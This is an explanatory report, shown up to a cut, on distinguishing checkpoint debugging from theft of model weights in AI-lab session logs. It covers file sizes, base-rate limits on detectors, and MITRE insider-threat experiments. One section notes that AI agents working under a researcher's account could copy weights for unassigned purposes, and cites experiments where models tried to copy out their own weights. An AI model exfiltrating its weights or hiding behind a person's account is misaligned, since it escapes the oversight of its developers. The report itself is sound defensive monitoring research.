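# Telling legitimate checkpoint debugging from theft of model weights in researchers' session records

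## Why debugging a checkpoint and stealing one leave similar records

A trained language model is stored on disk as files of numbers called weights, which training adjusted until the model became good at predicting text. Running the model requires only the weights and a comparatively short program that does the arithmetic, and further training can remove any safety behaviour the developer added. Companies that sell access to a model without publishing it therefore guard the weights closely against exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of the environment meant to hold it.

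Researchers at AI companies open, copy and analyze model files as a normal part of their job. Their computers keep session records of the commands, notebook cells, file operations and transfers they run. A security team would like to use these records to notice a theft in time, but this is difficult because a theft can begin with the same commands as a debugging session, run by the same kind of person on the same files.

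### The files and their sizes

Developers commonly store each weight in 2 bytes, so the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB and fit on an ordinary portable drive.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually from partway through training, and it often also includes the state of the optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights. A run can't properly resume without this state. The widely used Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight (roughly, which way recent corrections have pushed it and how large they were), typically at 4 bytes each, and many programs also keep a more precise 4-byte version of the weight itself. With the optimiser state, a checkpoint takes up roughly 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, or 0.84 to 1.12 TB for the 70-billion-parameter model. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an infrastructure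 company's account of training a 102-billion-parameter model on 504 GPUs in late 2025, reports a measured size of about 1,295 GB per save, or 12.7 bytes per parameter.

A thief who only wants to run the model can drop the optimiser state and copy 140 GB instead of a terabyte. Engineers who want to test the model or serve it to customers drop it for the same reason, so weights-only copies are among the most ordinary files a lab has.

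Activations are the numbers a model computes while turning a particular input into an output. A file of activations can't be used to run the model, but it can be far bigger than the model. For a layer whose internal vectors have 8,192 entries, at 4 bytes per entry, the activations for a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) fill about 33 TB. Researchers also look at gradients, the corrections that training computes for each weight. A tensor is an array of numbers, and when researchers write arrays of any of these values to disk for inspection, the result is a tensor dump.

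At the other extreme, a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to some of the model's matrices. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a full correction would need 67 million numbers. A rank-16 correction is the product of two thin matrices, 8,192 × 16 and 16 × 8,192, which together hold 262,144 numbers. If two such matrices in each of 80 layers are corrected this way, the adapter has about 42 million numbers and takes up 84 MB. It does nothing without the base model, but sometimes the base model is public, as with the adapter that Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *Agaram 2.5B*, trained on Google's Gemma 4 to compare with their own Tamil-language model. The small file then contains everything the developer added, and an alarm triggered only by large files will miss it.

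### Ordinary reasons to copy a model

Most checkpoint copying happens because computers break. Meta's OPT-175B, an older model with 175 billion parameters, is unusually well documented because Meta published a 114-page logbook that its on-call engineers kept. The run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, according to the reference page *OPT-175B*. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) count at least 35 manual restarts caused by hardware failures and estimate more than 70 automatic ones. In a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the bad ones and resumed from the last saved checkpoint. One logbook entry, quoted in the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, reads "Node down - requeue for 12.52a". According to another entry, idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, which gave engineers a reason to fix failures at night instead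 of waiting until morning. The tools in Meta's logbooks include an option for uploading to Azure, the Microsoft cloud where the run took place.

Few teams publish such records, and the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that complete logbooks are rarely released. The newer figures that do exist show the same pattern. Lablup detected 523 checkpoint saves in 55 days, most of them a little over two hours apart, and storage use grew by about 510 TB over the period, mainly from accumulating checkpoints. Loading everything back after a restart took 33 minutes on average. Software often restarted the run automatically, typically trying again after 11 minutes. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster that saved much more often, typically every five minutes, which would be 288 times a day. A run may also have to stop and reload when nothing has broken. On two research clusters at Meta,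 no job could run for longer than seven days, and users submitted about 7,200 and 4,400 jobs a day, according to *Revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, a page of quotations from Meta's 2024 paper.

Researchers whose machines might shut down without warning have good reason to copy checkpoints to a different machine early. Kumaresan and colleagues rented their machines, and during the training of an earlier model, one shut itself down before anyone had copied off the final checkpoint. The team had to repeat the last 4,221 training steps. *AXLearn* (2025), a training framework, can automatically save checkpoints to Amazon's or Google's cloud storage in the background, while a separate process deletes old ones to save money. This routine storage management leaves a log of large uploads followed by deletions, which looks suspicious.

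A second family of tasks begins with a loss spike, a sudden rise in the measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, which should fall during training. When this happened to OPT-175B, Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They looked for a point at which the loss scale (a multiplier that stops tiny gradients from rounding to zero) was still at 1.0 or above, and after which the final layer's activations trended downward instead of growing without limit. When the logged statistics don't settle a question like that, the natural next step is to open the checkpoints on either side of the spike and dump tensors from both. Researchers also compare arrays to find software bugs such as faults in the code that splits tensors across GPUs, one of which wasted some of the early OPT runs.

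Engineers also convert checkpoints from one format to another. Training on many GPUs can leave a checkpoint in pieces, which an engineer has to combine into one usable model file. Another conversion shrinks the model so that it runs on smaller machines. The Tamil model has 2.53 billion parameters and takes up about 5.1 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, while its 8-bit version is 2.69 GB. The converted file has a different format and size but contains essentially the same model, so a reviewer can connect it to the original only through the record of the session that made it.

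Comparing runs means reading checkpoints in bulk. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) evaluated OPT models of several sizes every 4,000 steps early in training and every 10,000 or 20,000 steps later. A monitor watching file access would see one account reading through whole directories of models. Some tuning methods also overwrite the weaker runs with copies of the stronger ones every few passes through the data.

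Evaluation also involves moving files, because tests often run on different hardware from training. Kumaresan and colleagues released the checkpoint from step 700 of a fine-tuning run that went on to step 1,029, and they had earlier given their volunteers a complete model privately, which was an authorised transfer of full weights. Weights on a laptop are also weaker evidence of theft than they seem. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to do this less.

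The largest writes may come from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, August 2024) describes training more than 400 sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into simpler features, on Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, roughly 160,000 times the size of the 140 GB model. Activations from one location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, over 8 billion tokens, took about 100 tebibytes. They saved the activations because storing them for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than computing them again once. Gemma 2's weights are public, but the same research on a secret model would write just as much data, and an alarm based on bytes alone would go off for the interpretability team long before it went off for a thief.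 Gemma Scope 2, released in 2025 and described in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), covers the Gemma 3 family up to 27 billion parameters.

### Two sessions, one record

Suppose a researcher on a 70-billion-parameter training run starts work one evening after the loss has spiked. The session record below is tidied up, and its details are invented.

| Time | Account | Command | Path | Bytes | Destination |
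|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:47 | researcher-17 | list files | main run's checkpoints | – | – |
| 21:51 | researcher-17 | load weights | step 48,000, before the spike | 140 GB read | GPU machine |
| 22:02 | researcher-17 | load weights | step 48,500, after the spike | 140 GB read | GPU machine |
| 22:14 | researcher-17 | write tensor dump | four layers from each checkpoint | 14 GB written | team scratch storage |
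| 22:31 | researcher-17 | save weights only | new file made from step 48,000 | 140 GB written | team scratch storage |

In session A, the researcher suspects that a recent software update caused the spike and that the weights themselves are fine. She wants a clean copy to run under the old software tomorrow. In session B, the same researcher has accepted a job with a competitor and wants a copy to take with her. The spike is real in both sessions, and the first forty minutes of session B may even be honest work.

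The table records who ran which command and when, the path, the number of bytes and where they went, but not why. Any detector given only these five lines, whether a rule, a statistical model or an experienced analyst, has no basis for scoring A and B differently.

Because the two sessions are identical up to 22:31, no detector can be perfect on that part of the record, and the copy alone can't establish guilt or innocence. Records can still be useful. Over many sessions, thieves might turn out to load checkpoints from other people's projects more often than debuggers do, and that difference would be informative even though theft is rare. The two sessions may also diverge after 22:31, because in B the copy eventually has to go somewhere, as a later section describes.

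Better logging helps only partly, because even detailed logs mostly record what people did rather than why. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulates a large technology company with 35 log sources, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems and with more logging than most real companies have. One source records file operations with the account, path and dataset, and another totals reads and writes for each account and dataset every five minutes. Others record every command typed in a remote session, every loading of a checkpoint onto an accelerator, and outgoing network flows, including whether policy allowed them. The closest thing to a record of purpose is in the emergency access logs, where each grant includes a justification and an incident. A reviewer can check that the incident happened, but the person using emergency access writes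 the justification and can type anything.

Real research records have the same gap. Ai2's *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, a public run record from February 2024, gives a start time, a running time of 20 minutes and 27 seconds, the command, the exact version of the code and the computer's specifications. The notes field appears to be blank. The start time is 3:05 a.m., but without a time zone, a security analyst can't tell whether the run started at an unusual hour. The OPT team dealt with the gap by keeping the logbook alongside their automatic charts because, in the words of *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, "curves alone do not explain intent". A logbook like that would help a reviewer with session A. It would help less with session B, because the same researcher could give the same spike as the reason for the session.

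The proposed signs of model theft can also appear in legitimate work. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests watching for unusually large downloads from the store that holds a company's models, for odd promotions of test models to production, and for access to large amounts of model data followed by a similar spike in outgoing traffic. The first check would flag many evaluations. The outgoing spike is a better signal because it takes the destination into account, but a team copying a checkpoint off a rented machine to save it also produces one.

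### When the researcher is an AI agent

Even the "who" column has become less reliable. AI agents, models that run commands on their own to reach a goal, now do part of the work in research sessions. An agent that a researcher starts from her own terminal usually inherits her permissions, and its commands appear under her name. If she asks it to find the cause of the loss spike and it decides to make a weights-only copy as a test, the table above would look the same as if she had made the copy herself. It would not show whether she asked for the copy or the agent chose to make it, whether sensibly, by mistake, or for some purpose that nobody gave it. In Canale's simulated logs, each account belongs to either a person or a service, so an agent working under a researcher's account would count as the researcher.

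Insider-risk rules have a similar gap. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out that AI models in US government agencies now hold authorised access much as staff do, while most of the rules on insider risk refer to "a person". They list attempts by models to copy out their own weights among the behaviours researchers have seen in experiments, but add that behaviour in a contrived test doesn't necessarily carry over to real use. Their memo concerns government, but the point about authorised access also applies to AI developers. Giving each agent its own account would make the "who" column accurate. Agents are also easier to investigate in one respect, because a developer can keep their instructions and the steps they took, which are closer to a statement of purpose than anything in a person's command history.

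### No test on real laboratory sessions

No published study appears to have tested whether people or software can tell checkpoint debugging from weight theft in the real session records of an AI laboratory. Canale's simulation comes closest. One of its 26 attack types is a personal evaluation job that loads the production checkpoint. The simulation also includes legitimate activity whose record resembles an attack: emergency repairs, routine administration, launches of new services, nightly backups, performance profiling and newly installed software. It doesn't include checkpoint debugging. That omission may be reasonable for a locked-down production system, where a personal job might have no reason to touch the production model. But such jobs could be routine in a research group, and the simulation can't be used to estimate how many of them a detector would flag.

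Research on weight theft has mostly studied settings other than researchers' sessions. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who controls a server that answers users' questions and hides pieces of the weights in the answers. Their defence reruns the model with the same prompt and random seed and checks whether it would plausibly have produced each token. For a 1 TB model sending out 1,000 GB of traffic a day, they estimate that this check lengthens a theft from about one day to more than 200. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds up such evidence across responses. On honest traffic, the total never rose above 0.15 over 250 responses, compared with an alarm level of about 5.3. However, attackers who took the seed into account set off the alarm only in some settings.

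These methods work because the same model, prompt and seed should give nearly the same text, which provides a reference for comparison. A researcher's session has no such reference, because nobody can run session B again with an honest person at the keyboard and see whether the 140 GB file still appears.

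## How the rarity of theft limits any detector

Without an honest version of a session to compare it with, a detector has to rely on how often a pattern appears in thefts and how often it appears in ordinary work. Because almost all sessions are ordinary work, a pattern that appears in only 1% of honest sessions can still come from honest researchers nearly every time it appears.

### Bayes' rule

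Suppose a company records N sessions. The base rate, b, is the share of them that involve theft. The detector's recall, r, is the share of theft sessions it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of legitimate sessions it flags. There are bN theft sessions, of which the detector flags rbN, and (1 − b)N honest ones, of which it flags f(1 − b)N. A reviewer with an alert on the screen wants to know the precision, the share of alerts that concern a real theft:

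precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule. In the usual notation it reads P(theft | alert) = P(alert | theft) × P(theft) / P(alert), where the bar means "given". Dividing true alerts by false ones, instead of by all alerts, gives a version that is easier to use:

odds of theft after the alert = b/(1 − b) × r/f

The first factor is the odds of theft before anyone looked at the session. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the alert is if the session is theft than if it is legitimate work.

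Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives a medical example. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it never misses a case but wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test flags the one who is ill and about ten who are not, so someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease. People who guess about 99% have ignored how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

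### Axelsson's argument

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. His example was a small site with a couple of dozen users and a million log records a day. He counted ten records as one event, which gave 100,000 events a day, and assumed that two of them were intrusions. If the software caught both and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless events, about 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But if it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless events, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every intrusion.

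The difference follows from the odds formula. Recall can't exceed 100%, so improving it from 70% multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.43 at most, while every tenfold cut in the false-positive rate multiplies it by ten. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's performance more than failures to recognise intrusions do.

His longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), also considered the person who answers the alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he used research on power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. He then compared his target false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. Detectors that flag unusual behaviour raised at least ten times as many false alarms as the target allowed, while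 a few that look for known attack patterns came close to meeting it.

### 2.5 million sessions

This example uses assumed numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic. A company that trains AI models has 1,000 researchers who each run 10 sessions a day on 250 days a year, or 2.5 million sessions a year. One researcher steals a model over 5 sessions. The base rate is then 1 in 500,000, a tenth of Axelsson's.

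A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 4.5 of the theft sessions on average, along with about 25,000 honest ones. Its precision would be about 0.02%, or one real alert in roughly 5,600. Perfect recall would raise the number of true alerts only from 4.5 to 5, and precision would still be about 0.02%.

For one alert in ten to be real, there could be only nine false alerts for each true one, or about 40 false alerts in the whole year. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0016%, or one honest session in 62,000.

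At least one working security team has seen a precision below 0.02%, so that figure need not reflect pessimistic assumptions. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Only about 0.01% related to a successful attack. Another 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the alert correctly matched its rule but the activity had a legitimate explanation. An alert on a checkpoint debugging session would belong in that group. Despite the volume of alerts, 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from them.

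### Sessions or people

The company could instead add up each researcher's activity over the year and decide once whether to flag that person. One researcher in 1,000 is a thief. If the detector still catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of honest researchers, then for every 1,000 researchers it would flag 0.9 thieves on average and about 10 honest people, a precision of about 8%. Police in Cardiff got a similar result in 2017, when they scanned the faces of about 170,000 football fans. According to Scientific American, 2,297 of the 2,470 matches were wrong, a precision of 7%.

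Most of the improvement from 0.02% to 8% is illusory, since the detector's stated rates haven't changed. Some of it is real, because evidence scattered over five sessions now counts together. A detector that independently caught each theft session only 37% of the time would still catch at least one of the five 90% of the time.

The rest of the improvement comes from assuming a far better detector, because a 1% false-positive rate per person-year is about 2,500 times stricter than a 1% rate per session. An honest researcher runs 2,500 sessions a year, so at 1% per session she would set off about 25 false alarms. If the alarms fell at random, her chance of having none all year would be about one in 80 billion, and the company would flag everybody. To flag only 1% of honest researchers in a year, a detector that works session by session would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 250,000.

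In practice, false alarms tend to cluster among certain people, which makes this problem less severe. An interpretability researcher who writes enormous files may set off the same alarm every day. In the extreme case, all 25,000 false alerts could come from ten people who trigger one in every session, and the rate would then be 1% by either count. The company could investigate those ten people once and adjust its rules for them.

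The larger unit delays detection, since a yearly score may arrive months after the weights were stolen. Researchers often settle on the user-day, one person's activity on one day. *ADSAGE* (2020), a method for finding insider threats, looks for suspicious individual events but measures its recall by user-day. Other studies use different units, so a false-positive rate means little unless its unit is known. Canale counts recall per attack and precision per alert, and groups the alerts on one person or machine within 24 hours into a dossier for an analyst to open. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, counts individual packets of network traffic. For an organisation receiving 2.5 TB a day, he calculates that a 0.37% false-positive rate would keep about 37,000 analysts busy on every shift.

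### How much evidence it takes

In the example, the prior odds that a given session belongs to a theft are 1 to 500,000. The detector's likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90, so an alert raises the odds to about 1 to 5,600. For theft and honest work to be equally probable, the evidence would need a combined likelihood ratio of 500,000.

A single signal probably won't have a likelihood ratio that high, but the ratios of independent signals multiply. Three signals with a ratio of 80 each give 80 × 80 × 80 = 512,000, which is just enough. A ratio of 80 is demanding but not absurd. A signal has that ratio if it appears in 80% of thefts and 1% of honest sessions.

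Multiplying the signals' ratios is valid only if the signals are independent. Suppose the three signals are reading another team's checkpoint, writing a weights-only copy and moving an unusual number of bytes, and each appears in 1% of honest sessions and 80% of thefts. If they were independent, all three would appear together in only one honest session in a million. But an engineer rescuing a colleague's failed run does all three for the same reason. Suppose that half of the honest sessions with the first signal also have the second, and half of those also have the third. All three then appear together in 1 honest session in 400. If they still appear together in 51% of thefts, as they would if independent, the combined ratio is about 205 instead of 512,000, and the odds that a session with all three signals is a theft are about 1 to 2,400.

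A detector that requires several signals also misses the thefts that lack one of them, which in this example is nearly half. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyzes the general case. As a system requires more matching attributes before it flags someone, false positives fall very fast, but at some point the system also starts to miss real targets, and precision can level off.

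### Alert budgets

However a company combines its signals, people have to review the resulting alerts, and the alert budget is the number of false alerts they can examine each day. Canale sets it at ten and measures how many attacks a detector finds before exceeding it. In his simulated company, simple rules matching known bad patterns found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alerts a day. Limited to 100 false alerts a day, they found 1%. Detectors find a smaller share of attacks within the budget as a company grows, because the number of events rises and the budget may not. With ten times as many machines and users, that share halved.

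Ten false alerts a day would be 2,500 a year for the company in the example, or a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the detector kept its 90% recall, one alert in about 560 would be real. The workload would be manageable, but a reviewer could still go months without seeing a real alert.

Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams*, used a much larger review budget on simulated records of 4,000 employees. Their system ranked user-days from most to least unusual, and analysts would have to review the top 250 each day to catch 90% of the malicious ones. The test period had about 70 weekdays and 20 malicious user-days, so analysts would review roughly 17,500 user-days to find 18 malicious ones. This also assumes that analysts recognise every real threat they review, which the two identical sessions in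 the previous section give good reason to doubt.

The right alert budget depends on how long a review takes. Erbacher uses a figure of 12 alerts an hour, or five minutes each. At that rate, the original detector's 100 false alerts a day would take a little over eight hours to review, so one analyst could almost keep up. Five minutes is enough to see that a session has a matching job or incident, but finding out why somebody made a copy could take an hour. If every review took that long, the same alerts would need a dozen analysts.

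### Scores that hide false alarms

Research papers often describe detectors with scores that look excellent at any base rate. The worst of these is accuracy, the share of sessions a detector classifies correctly. In the example, software that never raised an alert would be 99.9998% accurate, compared with 99% for the detector with 90% recall. Erbacher objects that accuracy gives credit for every harmless item correctly ignored, and that these correct results are worthless and overwhelmingly numerous.

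The area under the curve is misleading in a less obvious way. A detector usually gives each session a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which it raises an alert. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold produces a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. But the area covers false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and the company in the example could use only those below about 0.0016%. An undated blog post, *The Base Rate Fallacy Revisited*, describes a detector of malicious web addresses with an area of 0.987. It caught 99% of the malicious addresses with a false-positive rate of 10%. If one address in a million is malicious, only about one alert in 100,000 is real.

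Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend plotting precision against recall for such lopsided data. This helps only if the test data are about as lopsided as real data, because precision depends on the base rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists two separate mistakes: choosing an unsuitable measure, and misreading a suitable one by ignoring the base rate.

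F1, a single score that combines precision and recall, can also mislead. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which tests language models on simulated company records, reports two models with the same F1 of 0.80. One escalated three people and had a false-positive rate of 2.1%, while the other escalated forty-one and had a rate of 81.3%.

Erbacher found papers using "false alarm rate" to mean the share of harmless items flagged, the share of alerts that are false, and several other things, so the term needs checking. The example detector's rate is 1% by the first definition and 99.98% by the second.

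### Nobody knows the base rate

All these calculations depend on how often researchers steal models, and the figure of one theft a year is a guess. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may never notice the theft. If it does notice, it may keep quiet, and there appears to be no public register of such thefts.

Research on insider threats in general has the same problem. Greitzer and Ferryman, in *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools* (2013), point out that nobody knows how many malicious insiders a working organisation has, so nobody can calculate a detector's recall or false-positive rate there. They suppose that 0.05% or 0.01% of people are of real concern. At 0.01%, a sample of 10,000 people has a 37% chance of containing no malicious insiders, in which case a test on it could not measure recall.

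If each of 1,000 researchers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stealing a model in a given year, the company will have no thefts in 37% of years. A year without a known theft is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is lower than 1 in 1,000, even if the company detects every theft.

The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The table keeps the detector at 90% and 1%, and assumes that each theft involves a different person and five sessions.

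| Thefts | Precision per session | Session false-positive rate needed for one real alert in ten | Precision per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a year | 0.18% | 0.016% | 48% |
| 1 a year | 0.02% | 0.0016% | 8% |
| 1 in ten years | 0.002% | 0.00016% | 0.9% |

Nearly every alert on a session is false at any theft rate in the range, but the share of false alerts on people depends heavily on the rate, which the company doesn't know. At ten thefts a year, about half of flagged researchers are thieves, while at one theft in ten years, more than 99 out of 100 are innocent.

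Greitzer and Ferryman suggest a partial solution to this problem. Experts review a mixed list of people, some flagged by the tool and others picked at random from the rest, without knowing which are which. In an invented example, the experts find 24 of 50 flagged people worth pursuing and 1 of 50 others, a ratio of 24. This ratio shows whether the tool saves the experts time. The paper calls it a Bayes factor, but it can't be used as the likelihood ratio in the odds formula because it compares flagged people with unflagged ones, not thieves with honest people. Any mistakes the experts make also affect the ratio.

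### Why screen at all

A detector with low precision can still be useful. Most fire alarms are false, according to Scientific American, but people keep their detectors because a false alarm does little harm and a missed fire can kill people. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in security, where acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring them all makes the detector pointless.

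Suppose a stolen model would cost the company $100 million, and the alerts give it a one-in-ten chance of stopping the theft in time. If there is one theft attempt a year, the alerts are worth $10 million a year, or $400 for each of the 25,000 alerts. A five-minute check costs far less. With one attempt every ten years, each alert is worth $40, which is much closer to the cost of the check. These figures are as hypothetical as the base rate, but they show that alerts can be worth checking even when only one in 5,600 is real, if a theft would be very costly and the first check is cheap.

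The usual way to exploit this is to test in stages. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector tests for employees of American security agencies, compares this to cancer screening, where a cheap test picks out the people who need a biopsy. In the example, an automatic comparison with job and incident records might clear 99% of the falsely flagged sessions and keep 90% of the real thefts. That would leave about 250 false alerts and 4 true ones a year, or roughly one alert per working day, of which one in 63 would be real. However, the second check has to make different mistakes from the first. This one would clear a thief who works during a real loss spike, because the spike would be on file as an incident.

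Session records are much more useful once there is some other reason for suspicion. The National Research Council describes a test where about 81% of the people flagged are guilty if half of those tested are guilty, but only about 0.4% are if 1 in 1,000 of those tested is guilty. If a company's weights turned up at a competitor and 20 people could have taken them, each person's initial probability of guilt would be 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 500,000. The same alert, with a likelihood ratio of 90, would then raise that probability to 83%.

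Screening everyone also does harm beyond the expense of reviewing alerts. The council lists lower morale, lost productivity and good people who leave or never apply. It also found that many security officials believed passing the test cleared a person of suspicion. A session that raises no alert is unlikely to belong to the theft mainly because theft is so rare. In the 2.5-million-session example, the chance is 1 in 500,000 before the detector runs and about 1 in 5 million if it raises no alert. A thief whose methods the detector doesn't recognise would still pass every time.

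## Experiments that compare malicious and legitimate users

To calculate a signal's likelihood ratio, a company has to know how often the signal appears in thefts, and it may have no known thefts to count. Several research groups have dealt with this by asking some volunteers to steal files and others to do similar work honestly. Because the experimenters decide who steals, they can compare the two sets of records without guessing at anyone's motives.

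### Two reasons to collect documents

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, ran an early experiment of this kind on 61 of its employees. *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) explains that the researchers told the volunteers the study was about software that blocks keystroke logging, which gave them a reason to accept monitoring. Without this cover story, the researchers would have had to ask the honest group not to behave maliciously, which would have revealed the study's purpose. The person who ran the sessions didn't know the hypothesis either, so the study was double-blind.

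The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to one of two stories. In both, the volunteer had money troubles. In the malicious story, they had accepted a better-paid job elsewhere and had to bring inside information about a sensitive contract. In the benign story, they were researching a topic for a high-profile team, and excellent work would earn them a promotion. Everyone got a monitored laptop and ten hours, spread over seven days, to search the company's intranet and the internet, then handed in their findings on a CD.

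The malicious group tended to run more searches, download everything they could find on the topic and hand over whole documents, while the honest group gathered less and spent time organising it. On average, the malicious volunteers delivered 375 MB and the honest ones 69 MB. The malicious group also split the work into more sessions and more often reached information by indirect routes, which the researchers interpreted as attempts to avoid the monitoring. The honest group showed no significant signs of this.

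These are differences between groups, and a detector has to classify individuals. A few people who copied everything could account for much of the gap between 69 and 375 MB, and the 2009 summary gives no threshold with a recall and a false-positive rate. It also lists the behaviours that differed without listing those that didn't, so a reader can't tell how many the team tried. Caputo, Maloof and Stephens (2009), in *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets*, call the results preliminary. (The experiment grew out of ELICIT, a MITRE detection system covered in a later section.)

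The laptops also recorded many events that users had not caused on purpose, such as programs saving files automatically and browsers deleting cookies. The researchers had to remove these events by hand before they could study what the users did. A training cluster has the same problem on a much larger scale because of its automatic saves and restarts.

The quantity clue probably works poorly for model weights. A person can summarise a document, but a checkpoint is useful only whole, so the researcher in sessions A and B needs the same 140 GB whether she wants to test the model or steal it. The other half of the finding, that honest volunteers made something out of what they collected, is more promising. A researcher who is debugging usually produces a test run, a comparison of tensors or a bug report, and a weights-only copy that nobody ever loads would lack this sort of follow-up. Nobody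 appears to have tested the idea on checkpoints, though, and forgotten copies are probably common on research storage. In session A, the clue would also take at least a day to appear, because the researcher doesn't plan to run her copy until the next day.

### A customer or a competitor

MITRE later ran larger experiments on its live network. In 2018, 150 employees working on site searched for sensitive information and collected it. In 2021, another 150 working from home did the same and also sent the information out of the company. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes three groups in the 2021 study. The benign group sent the information to a government customer as if this were part of their everyday job. The malicious group had a nearly identical scenario but sent the information to a competitor. The "super malicious" group had the same instructions as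 the malicious group, but its members were experts in attacking and defending computer systems.

Sensors recorded more than 10 TB of data on applications, files, messages, printing, web browsing and network activity during the week of the task and the weeks before and after it. Interviewers then asked the participants what they had done and why. The experiment is close to what a security team would want, because the honest and malicious participants moved the same kind of information out of the same network.

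The results suggest that theft is hard to recognise at the moment of transfer. MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), a 2023 re-analysis, found that many of the ways participants removed data broke no rules, and that many were visible in the logs but hard to tell from legitimate use. According to MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators for Malicious Evasion*, colleagues also routinely used some of the techniques for legitimate work.

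MITRE recommends watching what people do before any data leaves, because the malicious participants searched for and collected information differently from the benign ones. Most of the useful indicators came from the user's own machine and couldn't be seen in network traffic. This supports using session records, which also capture what happens on the machine.

Some plausible signals were of little use. MITRE advises against treating work outside normal hours as a warning sign unless it is extreme, so the 21:47 start of the checkpoint session would mean very little. The order of events hardly helped either. The researchers built 5,957,005 sequences out of about 8,000 activities they had already identified as possible indicators, and only 13 sequences looked potentially useful for picking out the malicious participants. Chance alone would produce about 13 if useless sequences met the criterion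 once in 458,000 tries. MITRE suggests looking for combinations of risky activities in any order, but adds that nobody yet knows how close together in time the activities should be.

The same caution applies to the individual indicators. The combined data from 2018 and 2021 covered 8,626 kinds of activity and only 300 people. Even if none of those activities were related to malice, a conventional test at the 5% level would pick out about 430 of them. MITRE may have guarded against this, but it doesn't explain how in its public summaries. MITRE's *Malicious Insiders' Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* (UAM is user activity monitoring) describes the indicators as statistically significant and ready for evaluation in working security programmes, so they had not yet been tested on new people. MITRE gives the full list to managers of such programmes but doesn't publish it.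 This keeps the list from thieves but makes independent checking difficult.

### Were the standard tools really unhelpful?

MITRE also concluded that anomaly detection and data-loss prevention "were not helpful for detecting insider risk". Anomaly detection flags departures from the usual behaviour of a person or group. Data-loss prevention software looks for sensitive content on its way out of the company. The two-page summary doesn't name the products MITRE tried or give their settings or error rates, so readers can't tell whether the conclusion holds in general.

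The tools might have failed because of the experiment's design. Every participant, including the honest ones, was supposed to send sensitive information off the network, so a data-loss tool that worked perfectly would have flagged all three groups. An anomaly detector would probably have flagged everyone too, since they had all been given an unusual assignment. Neither tool could separate the groups without information identifying one recipient as a customer and the other as a competitor.

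The experiment supports the narrow conclusion that these tools don't separate thieves from honest people who make the same transfer. It provides much less evidence about whether the tools help in an ordinary week, when perhaps five employees in a thousand send out anything sensitive. A tool that narrowed a thousand people to those five would be useful even if it couldn't rank them. MITRE had the records to measure this because it monitored each person before and after the task, but the summary doesn't include such a figure.

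If a rule has already detected a weights-only copy of a checkpoint, a second tool that reacts to the same copy doesn't help distinguish session A from session B.

### Impostors on someone else's computer

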